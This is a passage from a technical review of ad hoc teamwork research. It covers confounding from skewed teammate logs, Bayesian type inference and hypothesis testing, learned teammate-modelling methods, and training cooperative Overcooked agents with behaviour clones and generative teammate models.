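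An agent that followed the misleading averages would always choose policy 2, and one that guessed at random would choose policy 1 a quarter of the time. The comparison agents chose policy 1 somewhat more often than that, probably because they could sometimes tell from a teammate's movements whether it resembled the hard or the easy one. An agent that knows which teammate it has can compare the policies for that teammate alone, and policy 1 does better with both the hard and the easy teammate. But all three teammates behave alike while chasing prey 1, so watching for longer may not help much.

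Xing and colleagues present this result as evidence that collecting more data does not solve type confounding. The test doesn't quite show that, because it lengthened each observation without adding records to the buffer. But the theory and simulations such as Rawat's engine example still support the claim well.

It is also unclear how much of the 40-point gap comes from the skew, because Xing and colleagues do not report the same test of watching time with evenly sampled records. Some of the published methods may learn poorly from stored games, skewed or not. In *DiTAC*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained versions of LIAM and ODITS on fixed datasets and paired them with unseen teammates. In a food-gathering game, both barely managed to collect a single item with their partner, although the pairings had not been deliberately skewed. Uncorrected CTCAT is the fairer comparison because it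 differs from the full method only in lacking the correction, and it also fell well short of the full method.

### Kidney stones and magazine subscriptions

Xing and colleagues also tried CTCAT on two real tables that contain a reversal. The first comes from a 1986 study by Charig and colleagues that compared open surgery for kidney stones with a less invasive "closed" procedure. The patient corresponds to the teammate, the size of the stone to the instance, and the treatment to the policy.

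| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

Open surgery did better with stones of either size but worse overall, because 75% of its patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the closed-surgery patients.

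The second table gives renewal rates for the magazine *American History Illustrated* in early 1979, which Wagner used in 1982 as a real-life example of Simpson's paradox. The overall renewal rate rose from 51% in January to 64% in February, although it fell in all five categories of subscription. Among customers who had come through a subscription service, only 21% renewed in January and 14% in February. These customers fell from 45% of the total in January to 9% in February, which raised the overall rate.

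CTCAT is easy to check against these tables, because anyone can calculate the right answer by *direct standardisation*, which applies each treatment's success rates to the same mix of patients, as in the ideal average from Alice's shop. Of the 700 kidney patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so open surgery scores 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.83, and closed surgery scores 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.78. The following table compares these figures, and the equivalent ones for the magazine, with each learning method's estimates.

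| | Open surgery | Closed surgery | January | February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate in the records | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Q-learning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Optimistic Q-learning | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| EXP3 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| UCB1 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Direct standardisation | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
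| CTCAT | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

CTCAT is within 0.01 of the standardised rate in every column. This is as close as one could expect, because Xing and colleagues added random noise to the success rates and their averages over ten runs vary by 0.01 to 0.02.

All five uncorrected methods preferred closed surgery and February. Ordinary Q-learning nearly reproduced the raw rates. The other four methods balance choosing the option that looks best so far against testing other options further, and some of their estimates are lower than any plausible recovery rate. For example, UCB1 estimated a recovery rate of 0.14 for open surgery, although 73% of even its large-stone patients recovered. This is probably because UCB1 soon stopped trying open surgery, so the estimate stayed near its starting value.

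These two tests confirm that CTCAT's arithmetic is correct, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent can detect confounding. Judging by their estimates, the uncorrected methods seem to have learned from treatments and outcomes without using stone size, so they could not have detected the confounding.

The two tables also don't involve teamwork in the usual sense, because each case has one decision and no partner whose actions the learner can watch. The magazine example fits especially poorly because nobody chose whether a subscription would come up for renewal in January or February, yet Xing and colleagues treat the two months as a choice between two sets of magazine content. A customer deciding in January had also presumably read many earlier issues, so the renewal rate is weak evidence about that month's content.

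### A label the other agents did not get

CTCAT needs a label showing which teammate produced each record, but Xing and colleagues list no such label among the inputs of the four published methods. Those methods did get a lot of information about behaviour, though none of it directly identifies which records came from the hard teammate and which from the easy one. LIAM, for example, learns during training to reconstruct what the teammate saw and did, and FIAM also receives the teammate's private observations as an input. According to *RecBayes* (2025), which proposes a later method for ad hoc teamwork, ODITS trains in settings where it can observe the full state of the game and its teammates' actions.

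The published methods therefore lacked information that CTCAT had, much like Alice before she split the cats by age. That information explains part of CTCAT's lead in predator-prey.

Xing and colleagues could have measured the size of that part with a simple control, an ordinary learner that receives the teammate's label during training and keeps a separate estimate for each known teammate. Without using any weights, this learner would find that policy 1 beats policy 2 by 0.40 to 0.05 with the hard teammate and by 0.96 to 0.88 with the easy one. They acknowledge that comparing policies separately for each instance would avoid the bias in theory, but they report no agent that does it. Uncorrected CTCAT can't serve as this control, because removing the correction also removes the only step that uses the label.

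The label is not an unfair advantage in itself, because CTCAT needs it only in training and can then choose a policy for a teammate it has never met. Recording the label is very easy in a simulator, but getting it from anonymous logs is harder. *Select to Perfect* (2024), which studies how to imitate the useful members of a group, describes the extreme case in which every agent appears only once, so a result can be credited only to the group as a whole. Clustering agents by their behaviour substantially reduced the error in estimating their individual contributions.

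Developers who already have a list of possible teammate policies could instead infer the missing labels. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) match each teammate to the listed policy that makes its recorded actions most likely. The labels might not have to be perfect. da Costa Cunha and colleagues simulated tasks such as pricing and advertising in which a hidden factor determined the best action. The earlier agent acted on a biased estimate of that factor, while the new learner received a noisy but unbiased one. The new learner used this estimate to deal with the hidden confounding, whereas a standard learner that ignored it only copied the earlier agent's average behaviour. Xing and colleagues report no test of how many wrong labels CTCAT can tolerate.

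In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), two kinds of agent received their teammates' true actions, but the agents' returns still did not improve as they played more episodes. The experiment tested adaptation during play, not confounding, but it suggests that agents can fail to use the information they have about teammates' behaviour.

### Two players and four policies

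The predator-prey experiment is convincing evidence that confounding can mislead standard agents, but much weaker evidence of how often it does. Xing and colleagues assembled the teammate type themselves, made sure its members shared a best response, and chose a strong skew. They evaluated the agents with one unseen teammate, whose list overlapped heavily with the known teammates' lists. The kidney and magazine tables are no better as evidence of frequency, because both are known examples of a reversal.

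The game is also small enough to make counting easy. Xing and colleagues studied only two-player teams and suggest larger ones as future work. With larger teams, the number of records per pairing could quickly become small. If the ego agent had three teammates drawn from ten possible instances, with repeats allowed, there would be 220 different groups of teammates and, with four ego policies, 880 pairings to count. Spread evenly, 10,000 records would give each pairing about 11, and a skewed log would leave many pairings with none.

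CTCAT's tallies are useful only if the same policy recurs, so restricting the agent to four fixed policies also avoids a problem that most learning agents would face. An agent that updates its neural network throughout training may never use exactly the same policy in two batches of games. Researchers would have to decide which versions are similar enough to count as one, and grouping them too broadly could hide some of the confounding. Xing and colleagues say their algorithm extends naturally to other learning methods, including ones that adjust a policy directly, but their experiments only involve choosing among fixed options.

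No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a later test of type confounding in ad hoc teamwork. Later research on learning teamwork from stored games has concentrated on other problems. Wang and colleagues, who share a co-author with the CTCAT paper, divided their teammates into separate training and test populations of 12 policies each, but did not vary which ego policies met which teammates. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork via Offline Goal-Based Decision Transformers*, name limited data, partial observability and adaptation during play as critical challenges, without mentioning confounding. A direct test would take fairly little effort for anyone with a set of programmed teammates, such as the onion specialists in the JaxAHT kitchen. It would need several degrees of skew and, most importantly, a comparison agent that is given the identity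 of the teammate that produced each record.

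## Agents that infer a teammate's type and test their guess

The skewed predator-prey records misled several methods, including LIAM, MeLIBA and ODITS. These three are learned versions of Bayesian type inference, an older method whose steps are simple enough to follow by hand. An agent that uses Bayesian type inference can also test its guess about the teammate statistically. Such a test can catch some errors, but not the one that misled these three methods.

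### Five actions to change a belief

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) sets out a general form of the method, called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). The designer first lists some hypothesised types. Each type is a complete behaviour, in effect a program that reads the history of the game and returns a probability for each action the teammate might take next. This is a narrower definition than a group of instances that share a best response.

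Each type $\theta$ gets a *prior* probability $P(\theta)$, which is the agent's belief before the teammate has done anything. As the game goes on, the agent multiplies the prior by the *likelihood*, the probability that a teammate of this type would have taken all the actions seen so far. Dividing by the total over all the types gives the *posterior*, the updated belief:

$$\Pr(\theta \mid H) = \frac{P(\theta)\,\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,\prod_t \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid H_t)}$$

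Here $H$ is the whole history, $a_t$ is the teammate's action at step $t$, $H_t$ is the history before that step, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)$ is the probability that a teammate of type $\theta$ takes that action given $H_t$. The agent computes the expected return of each of its actions with each type, averages these returns using the posterior as weights, and takes the action with the highest average.

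Over-representing a type in the log skews the prior in this calculation toward that type. Suppose 95% of the games in a kitchen log were with onion cooks and 5% with plate cooks, and the agent uses these shares as its prior. Its new partner is a plate cook, and each action the partner takes is twice as likely from a plate cook as from an onion cook. The odds that the partner is a plate cook then start at 1 to 19 and double with each action.

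| Actions seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a plate cook | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The correct type becomes the more probable one only after the fifth action. With an even prior, one action would be enough. The delay grows slowly with the imbalance, so a log with 99% onion cooks would require seven actions. It grows much faster as the types behave more alike. If each action were only 10% more likely under the plate-cook type, the agent would need 31 actions, nearly twice as many steps as a well-trained pair needs to finish the predator-prey game.

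The agent may change its behaviour before the correct type becomes the most probable, because its choice also depends on how much it could gain or lose. Suppose that going to the onions loses one soup if the partner is an onion cook and gains three if the partner is a plate cook. Going to the onions is then worthwhile once the probability of a plate cook passes 25%, which happens at the third action.

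In the kitchen, a delay of five steps is a quarter of one soup's cooking time, so it does little harm. It does more harm in a short game, or when an early mistake is hard to undo. A lopsided prior is correct if the agent will keep meeting 19 onion cooks for every plate cook, but it becomes a fault under distribution shift. Lack of coverage is worse, because an agent that copies its prior from a log without any plate cooks gives them a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

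### Early moves with lasting effects

Because a few observations can overturn a prior, researchers often treated the choice of prior as unimportant and gave every type the same probability. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) tested this assumption in 78 small games. In each game, two players repeatedly choose between two actions, and each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4. The players share a favorite outcome in 21 of the games and have different favorites in the other 57.

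HBA controlled one player and received a list of ten types, which always included the other player's true type. Some types were decision trees or small neural networks evolved by a genetic algorithm. Others were "leaders", "followers" and "triggers" that aim for a particular sequence of joint actions. The other player was one of these types in games of 100 rounds, and one of two learning players that model HBA's behavior in games of 10,000 rounds.

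Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting the prior. The uniform prior was the baseline. A random prior gave half of the types a probability of 0.0001 each and divided the remaining probability equally among the others. Four "value" priors favoured types expected to give a good result by some measure. The utility prior, for example, made each type's probability proportional to the tenth power of the payoff that HBA could earn with it, so a type with a payoff a third higher got about 18 times the probability. The last four priors were optimised to limit the loss from planning for the wrong type.

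HBA often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. Yet the choice of prior still significantly affected its long-run payoffs, with every class of types, opponents and games. This is because different priors can lead to different opening moves, and the other player reacts to those moves. For example, a trigger type cooperates until its partner departs from the expected sequence, then plays defensively for the rest of the game. If an agent makes one wrong move because of its prior, it may recognise the trigger type a round later, but by then it cannot restore cooperation.

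Planning further ahead did not reliably solve this. An agent that looks only a move or two ahead may open the same way whatever its prior, because the types it considers would not yet have acted differently. When it looks further ahead, their predicted actions differ, and the prior starts to affect the opening. With a long enough horizon, the agent can sometimes find a way to recover from a poor start, but the computation grows exponentially with planning depth.

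The random prior is the most informative comparison for skewed logs because it favours some types over others by about 2,000 to 1, far more than most datasets would. Its results did not differ consistently from those of the uniform prior. This is only partly reassuring, because the random prior favoured the true type about half the time, so its average mixes priors that favour the true type with priors that don't, whereas a prior learned from skewed logs would always disfavour a rare teammate. The utility prior did consistently raise HBA's own payoffs, although it carried no information about the opponent's type. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that it worked like optimism, leading HBA to open with actions that would earn high payoffs if the opponent was one of the favoured types.

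### What the beliefs converge to

The prior usually stops affecting the agent's predictions given enough time. Albrecht and colleagues prove that these predictions come arbitrarily close to the truth if the teammate never changes type, its type is on the agent's list, and the agent gives every listed type a starting probability above zero. Their proof extends a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer.

An agent can meet all these conditions and still never identify the type. In one of the paper's examples, the other player cooperates for as long as the agent does. Once the agent defects, the other player may start to defect forever, with a probability of 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other. Suppose the agent defects once and the other player responds by defecting forever. An agent with an even prior then favours the second type by five to one, and these odds never change, because both types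 act identically from then on. The effect of the prior is therefore permanent. An agent that began with 95% on the first type would still give it 79% after a thousand more rounds, even though it would have predicted every action in those rounds correctly.

The guarantee also fails if the teammate changes type during the game. If one type always plays A and another always plays B, the actions of a teammate that switches between them soon rule out both, and the formula divides zero by zero. Summing the probabilities of the observed actions, instead of multiplying them, can handle switching but can give wrong answers when the type is fixed. Albrecht and colleagues give a case in which the true type always plays A and the alternative plays A half the time. Summing then settles on a probability of two-thirds for the true type, instead of one. They prove that summing finds the right proportions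 of types if, in the long run, the types stop acting at random and stop choosing the same actions as one another.

### Testing the guess

With strangers, the hardest condition to meet is that the true type is on the agent's list. The agent can't tell from the posterior that a type is missing, because the probabilities always add up to 1 over the listed types, so something on the list always looks likely. Suppose the agent considers only onion cooks, who wait on 10% of steps, and plate cooks, who wait on 5%. Its partner waits five times in a row because it has lost its connection to the game. Starting from an even prior, the agent becomes 97% sure that its partner is an onion cook, although a real onion cook would wait five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts.

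Albrecht and colleagues therefore propose a separate test of whether a hypothesis could plausibly have produced the teammate's actions:

1. Record the actions that the teammate takes.
2. At each step, also draw an imaginary action from the probabilities that the hypothesis predicts, which builds up a second sequence of the same length.
3. Score how well each sequence fits the hypothesis, and take the difference. One of the scores divides the probability of each action by that of the likeliest action at that step.
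4. Draw more imaginary sequences to learn how large the difference tends to be when the hypothesis is true. In the experiments, 50 were enough.
5. Reject the hypothesis if the real difference would then be very unusual, meaning that its p-value is below 0.01.

The agent can test each type separately or test its whole weighted mixture of types as if it were a single type. If it keeps rejecting every type on its list, it can try new hypotheses or fall back on a cautious default policy.

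The test worked very well on players that follow a fixed series of random action probabilities and ignore everyone else. With suitable scores, it made the right decision in close to 100% of time steps, whether the players had 2, 10 or 20 actions. It was less reliable with the adaptive players from the 78 games, where it generally accepted correct hypotheses but had mixed success in rejecting wrong ones. This is because the test only uses the behaviour that the agent happens to provoke. For example, it cannot detect that a hypothesis is wrong if the player's decision tree differs from it only in a branch that the agent's own moves never reach.

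Having the agent act at random exposed more branches and improved the results, especially for decision trees, though accuracy with the neural networks stayed fairly low. Acting at random would also reduce the team's performance, since a cook serves less soup while moving at random to test a partner.

### Learned versions of the same idea

In large games, listing every teammate type and planning for each one takes too much work. The learned methods replace the list with an *embedding*, a short vector in which a neural network summarises the teammate.

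*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduced Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM). One network, the encoder, turns the ego agent's observations and actions into an embedding. A second network, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct the teammate's observations and actions from this embedding. The policy acts on the embedding and the ego agent's current observation, so the decoder isn't needed after training. In a communication game, the other agent's actions could be predicted from the embedding with over 90% accuracy after ten steps.

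LIAM has no explicit prior, but its training creates something similar. Papoudakis and colleagues trained it with ten fixed policies, each equally likely at the start of an episode, so the embedding begins as roughly an average over the ten and becomes more specific as evidence arrives. If one policy had supplied most of the training games, that average would presumably lean towards it. In all three test games, LIAM's returns were closer to those of FIAM, which has access to the other agent's observations and actions, than to those of an agent with memory but no model of others. But the tests used the same ten policies as the training, so they don't show how well LIAM handles unseen agents. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) adapts the method to teams in which every agent is learning.

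*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) presents MeLIBA, which trains an agent with partners drawn from a chosen distribution. By design, that distribution is also the agent's prior over partners. A network learns to predict the partners' future actions, representing a partner's permanent "character" separately from its "mental state", which can change at every step. The policy takes into account how uncertain the agent's belief about its partner is, so it can learn to give up a move to find out more when the information is worth it. MeLIBA outperformed agents that act on a single guess drawn from the belief and agents that have memory but no explicit model of others.

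A prior learned this way is harder to correct than an explicit one. If the designer of a Bayesian agent learns that half of its future partners will be plate cooks, they only need to change the prior probability of that type from 0.95 to 0.5. MeLIBA's prior is spread through the weights of its networks, so the obvious remedy is to retrain it with a different mix of teammates.

*Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents ODITS, which uses a continuous description of the current "teamwork situation" instead of fixed types. During training, one encoder learns this description from the full state of the game and the teammates' actions. The agent will not have this information after training, so a second encoder learns to estimate the description from the agent's own observations. The estimate sets some of the weights in the network that chooses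 the agent's actions.

Gu and colleagues trained ODITS with 8 teammate policies and tested it with 7 others. It beat three type-based methods in predator-prey and in Save the City, a game about constructing buildings and putting out fires. The comparison was a little unfair to the type-based methods, which are designed for agents that can see the whole game but were given only a partial view. In Save the City, even a single policy that made no distinction between teammates beat the type-based methods, probably because one agent can finish a building alone.

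ODITS learns from uniform samples of a replay buffer, meaning that every stored record is equally likely to be selected. The samples therefore reflect the buffer's mix of teammates and policies. If that mix is skewed, both the description of the teammate and the response to it can be skewed too.

*RecBayes* again uses a list of known possibilities, each a combination of a team and a task. It trains a separate policy for each combination and stores the same number of games from each. A recurrent network then learns to identify the combination from the agent's own observations and actions. During play, the agent mixes its policies, weighting each by the probability the network assigns to that combination. The experiments used food-gathering and predator-prey games with up to 970,200 states, in which the agent saw only a 5×5 window around itself.

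The results were near-optimal in 10 of 12 cases with one way of training the policies and in 11 of 12 with another. "Near-optimal" means at least 0.90 on a scale where random play scores 0 and an original team member scores 1. The scale is generous because random play is extremely slow. In one food-gathering case, *RecBayes* scored 0.92 but needed 37 steps on average, against 10 for the original team member. An agent that knew the team and task from the start needed 27 steps, so having to identify them explains only part of the gap.

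The experiments exclude entirely new teammates by design. The network's probabilities add up to 1 over the known combinations, so it would classify a team with a new teammate as one of those combinations. A test that can reject all of them could help.

### The right type with the wrong response

Alice could use a behavioural test to find out that the animal in front of her is not a cat, but not to find out that policy 1 is the wrong way to look after cats. The test uses only the teammate's actions and the probabilities that the hypothesis gave them. Two agents with the same hypotheses and the same history of play would therefore get the same p-value, even if one had stored policy 1 as its response to cats and the other had stored policy 2. Watching for longer makes the test more reliable, but doesn't show which response is better.

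A failed test might still give Alice a useful hint. If her idea of normal cat behaviour came mostly from adults, a kitten could fail the test, and she might start recording ages. But she would learn only that cats differ, and she would get no hint if the instances acted alike, as the predator-prey teammates did while chasing the prey they all wanted.

The problem affects agents that store responses learned from past returns. HBA in its pure form avoids it by planning each response from the game's rules and payoffs and a complete model of the teammate's behaviour. If that model is right, misleading averages of old results don't affect the response. *RecBayes* avoids the problem by training a separate policy for each known combination and never pooling different teams under one type. Both solutions are resource-intensive. Full planning quickly becomes infeasible in large games, and types were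 meant to remove the need for a separate policy for every teammate.

An agent has to look at returns as well as actions to detect a wrong response. If it knows which instance produced each record, it can compare the policies within each instance, as Alice did when she split the cats by age.

Without such labels, an agent could compare the return it expected with the return it achieves. Alice predicts from her log that policy 1 will please 60% of cat owners. If she used it for every new cat, and 60% of those cats were adults, it would please only 50% of owners. After about 100 cats, the shortfall would reach two standard errors, and she would have reason to be suspicious. She would learn almost nothing from a single stay, since 40% of owners would be displeased even if the inflated prediction were right. An agent that meets each stranger only once would therefore have to pool its results across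 many strangers.

Even a clear shortfall would not identify the cause, because a change in the mix of cats can produce one too. The check can also miss the error. If 80% of the new cats were adults, policy 1 would please 60% of them, as the log predicts, and Alice would see nothing wrong, even though policy 2 would have pleased 70%. She could find that out only by using policy 2 with some randomly chosen new cats, despite its lower ranking in her records. An agent that always plays its stored best response never makes that comparison, however carefully it tests its beliefs about the teammate.

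## Human game records that capture only some styles of play

Alice could compare her policies fairly by trying both on new cats, but every wrong choice would leave her with one fewer pleased customer. Game developers can avoid such losses by letting the ego agent practise with simulated people. They often build the simulation from recorded human games, so the agent prepares only for the styles of play that the simulation reproduces.

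### Practising with a clone

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tried this in their version of Overcooked, in which players cook onion soup. The game has since become a standard test of cooperation and has a successor, OvercookedV2. Their five kitchens include Coordination Ring, where two cooks share a narrow loop and collide unless they agree on a direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a central counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

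For each kitchen they followed the same recipe:

1. Record pairs of people playing together. After removing incomplete and very low-scoring games, they had 12 to 17 games per kitchen, 76 in all, each about 1,200 time steps long.
2. Split the games into two groups and train a neural network on each to predict a person's next action from the current situation. This technique is *behaviour cloning*, and the trained network is a clone of the recorded players.
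3. Put one clone in the kitchen as the teammate, and use reinforcement learning to train an ego agent that scores as highly as possible with it.
4. Test the ego agent with the other clone, then with real people.

The rival approach was *self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Agents trained this way had beaten human experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people, who each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the two self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. One self-play agent used only the top pot in its kitchen and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one.

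Carroll and colleagues suspected that the results depended partly on the quality of the clones, which predicted people poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Some clones also got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

### What the clone leaves out

Each clone learned from roughly six to nine games, played by at most about 18 people. Cloning can further narrow the range of playing styles, because it merges everyone's play into a single player.

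Suppose seven of ten recorded cooks always walk clockwise around the ring and three always walk anticlockwise. A clone with no memory of its earlier moves will choose clockwise 70% of the time when the situation doesn't show which cook is playing. If it faces that choice ten times in a game, it will always choose clockwise in about 3% of games and always choose anticlockwise in about six games per million. In the other 97% it changes direction at least once, which none of the ten cooks did. An ego agent trained with this clone therefore gets almost no practice with either real style.

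Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found such narrowing in Carroll and colleagues' clones. For each game in three kitchens, they calculated the share of the onions a player put in the pots and the share of the soups the player delivered. The clones' games covered only part of the range of the human games, so the simulation lacked styles that were in the record, in addition to the gaps in the record itself.

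The clones are also a poor test of new agents. Researchers often use them because human studies are expensive, but a high score with a clone may mean only that the agent plays well with a single blend of playing styles.

### Teammates with hidden preferences

By then, many researchers had stopped using human records and instead trained the ego agent with a *population* of simulated teammates produced by self-play. Yu and colleagues noticed that these teammates all pursue the game's official score, whereas people also have their own preferences.

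They demonstrated the problem in a new kitchen called Distant Tomato, where onion soup and tomato soup are worth the same but the tomatoes are further away. A soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns nothing. Every teammate in a standard self-play population learned to cook only onions. An ego agent trained with that population therefore kept adding onions to pots that its partner had started filling with tomatoes.

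Their remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each simulated teammate a secret reward:

$$R_w = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

Each $\phi$ records whether an event has just happened, such as picking up a tomato, and each $w$ is how much the teammate is rewarded or penalised for that event. The method draws the weights at random, so picking up a tomato can be worth 0, 10 or 20 to a teammate, and picking up an onion −5, 0 or 5. The teammate then learns to maximise its secret reward while a training partner maximises the official score. Yu and colleagues produced 36 such teammates per kitchen, kept the 18 whose games differed most in which events occurred, and added 18 ordinary ones. The final ego agent trained with both groups, and each of these 36 teammates was equally likely to appear.

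With a programmed teammate that only put tomatoes in pots, this agent scored 278 points in Distant Tomato, while three agents trained with ordinary populations scored between 16 and 23. The programmed teammate was not in the training pool, but the designers had anticipated a preference for tomatoes when they chose the events.

The results with people were more mixed. Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. Their agent clearly outscored the others in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen with three kinds of soup, but scored about the same as them in two simpler kitchens. In Distant Tomato, it matched the others when the person preferred onions, and it was the only agent that ever added a tomato to a pot that already contained tomatoes.

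This method addresses gaps in coverage. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would make a teammate play that way. The mix of teammates still comes from the designer's list of events and a random draw, because the proof does not show which rewards real people have or how common each one is.

That mix can matter a great deal. When Yu and colleagues kept all 36 hidden-preference teammates alongside the ordinary 18, the agent's score with cloned humans in Counter Circuit fell from about 107 to between 80 and 89. They attribute the drop to near-duplicates in the larger pool. But when the pool contained only those 36, the score was between 94 and 100, so duplicates can't be the whole explanation.

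### Turning each style into a point

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined simulated populations with human records in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. Their method, GAMMA, learns a model that generates new teammates, then trains the ego agent with them.

The model is a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder reads the record $\tau$ of one player's game and summarises the player's style as a list of 16 numbers, $z$. This list is a point in a *latent space*, where similar styles should lie close together. The decoder takes $z$ and the player's moves so far and predicts the next action. Training maximises

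$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the player's actions $a_t$. The second term penalises the encoder's distribution over possible points for that game, $q(z \mid \tau)$, for differing from a standard normal distribution, which is centred on zero and has equal spread in every direction. KL measures the difference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the encoder could scatter the games across the space and leave gaps where the decoder has never learned to act sensibly.

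GAMMA creates a teammate by drawing a point from the standard normal distribution and conditioning the decoder on it for a whole episode. Keeping the point fixed can prevent the blending of styles that affects a clone. Clockwise and anticlockwise cooks can have different points, so a teammate generated from either point can keep to one direction throughout. Points between known styles may also produce teammates whose styles are not in the records.

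Generating more teammates does not by itself correct an imbalance in the game records. A variational autoencoder learns to reproduce its training data, so if 90% of the games show one style, a well-fitted model will generate that style about 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues avoided an obvious imbalance in their simulated data by pairing the members of each population evenly to produce 100,000 games.

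### How a few human games move the mix

GAMMA's human-adaptive version starts with a model trained on simulated games. It encodes a small set of human games, averages their points to get $\bar z$, and then draws training teammates from $\mathcal{N}(\bar z, I)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. The cloud keeps its size and shape but has a new centre. Compared with the original mix, a teammate at point $z$ becomes more or less common by the factor

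$$\frac{p_h(z)}{p(z)} = \exp\left(\bar z \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \bar z \rVert^2\right)$$

where $p$ is the original density and $p_h$ the human-centred one. This is a form of reweighting, and it addresses distribution shift by making the training teammates more like the people whom the agent will meet.

It copies the average of the human record, but not the proportion of each type of player. Suppose the latent space had only one dimension, with onion specialists at +1 and plate specialists at −1, and the original distribution made the two equally likely. If 90% of the human games came from onion specialists, the average would be 0.8, and the new distribution would make onion specialists about 5 times as likely as plate specialists. If the specialists were at +2 and −2 instead, the average would be 1.6 and onion specialists would be about 600 times as likely. The ratio in the human record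 is 9 to 1 in both cases. With an even split, the average would be zero and the distribution would not change, even if it mostly produced generalists whom no human resembled.

Liang and colleagues also retrain the networks on the human games, which can change what each point means. In an early experiment with 11 human training games in one kitchen, retraining both networks gave a score of 34 with real people, while retraining only the decoder gave 104. They suspected the model had fitted those few games too closely. A stronger penalty $\beta$ later largely solved the problem.

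### Eighty people and nine agents

For the main test, Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The test used Counter Circuit and a new kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, which offers onion and tomato soup. Participants played one-minute games with nine agents in random order.

Three of the teammate populations came from earlier research. Fictitious co-play (FCP) uses self-play agents from different random starts, along with their earlier, less skilled versions. The maximum entropy population (MEP) adds a reward for varied behaviour. CoMeDi is designed to produce teammates whose conventions clash with one another. The table compares the ego agent's average team score after training directly with each source of teammates and after training with teammates generated by GAMMA. For human games, "direct" means training with a clone.

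| Source of teammates | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-Strategy, direct | Multi-Strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP and human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

GAMMA had the higher average in seven of the eight direct comparisons, although its small lead with MEP in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. The exception was Multi-Strategy Counter with human games alone, where the 2019 method outperformed GAMMA and every agent trained directly with a simulated population. Earlier studies had found simulated populations better than clones, so even a small record of human games can be more useful than those studies suggested.

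The human-adaptive version had the highest average score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report gains of 60% and 43% over the most competitive earlier methods, but their scores amount to gains of 20% over MEP in Counter Circuit and 9% over the clone-trained agent in Multi-Strategy Counter. The 9% gain was not significant.

The fairest way to judge what the human games add is to compare against GAMMA trained on MEP alone. The gain in Counter Circuit is 10 points, or half a soup, which is nearly three standard errors. The gain in Multi-Strategy Counter is about 5 points, which could easily be chance. Both gains include the effects of moving the cloud and retraining the networks, so it is unclear how much the new teammate mix helped.

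In Multi-Strategy Counter, no teammate in the CoMeDi population cooked with tomatoes. The generative model learned no tomato strategies either, and its agent scored only 34.7. Combining known styles can fill gaps between them, but here it did not introduce an ingredient that no teammate had used.

### Searching for the ego agent's weaknesses

GAMMA fixes its mix of teammates before training. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the mix to the ego agent's current weaknesses. Its method, GOAT, adds a third network that searches GAMMA's latent space for teammates with whom the ego agent does worse than it should.

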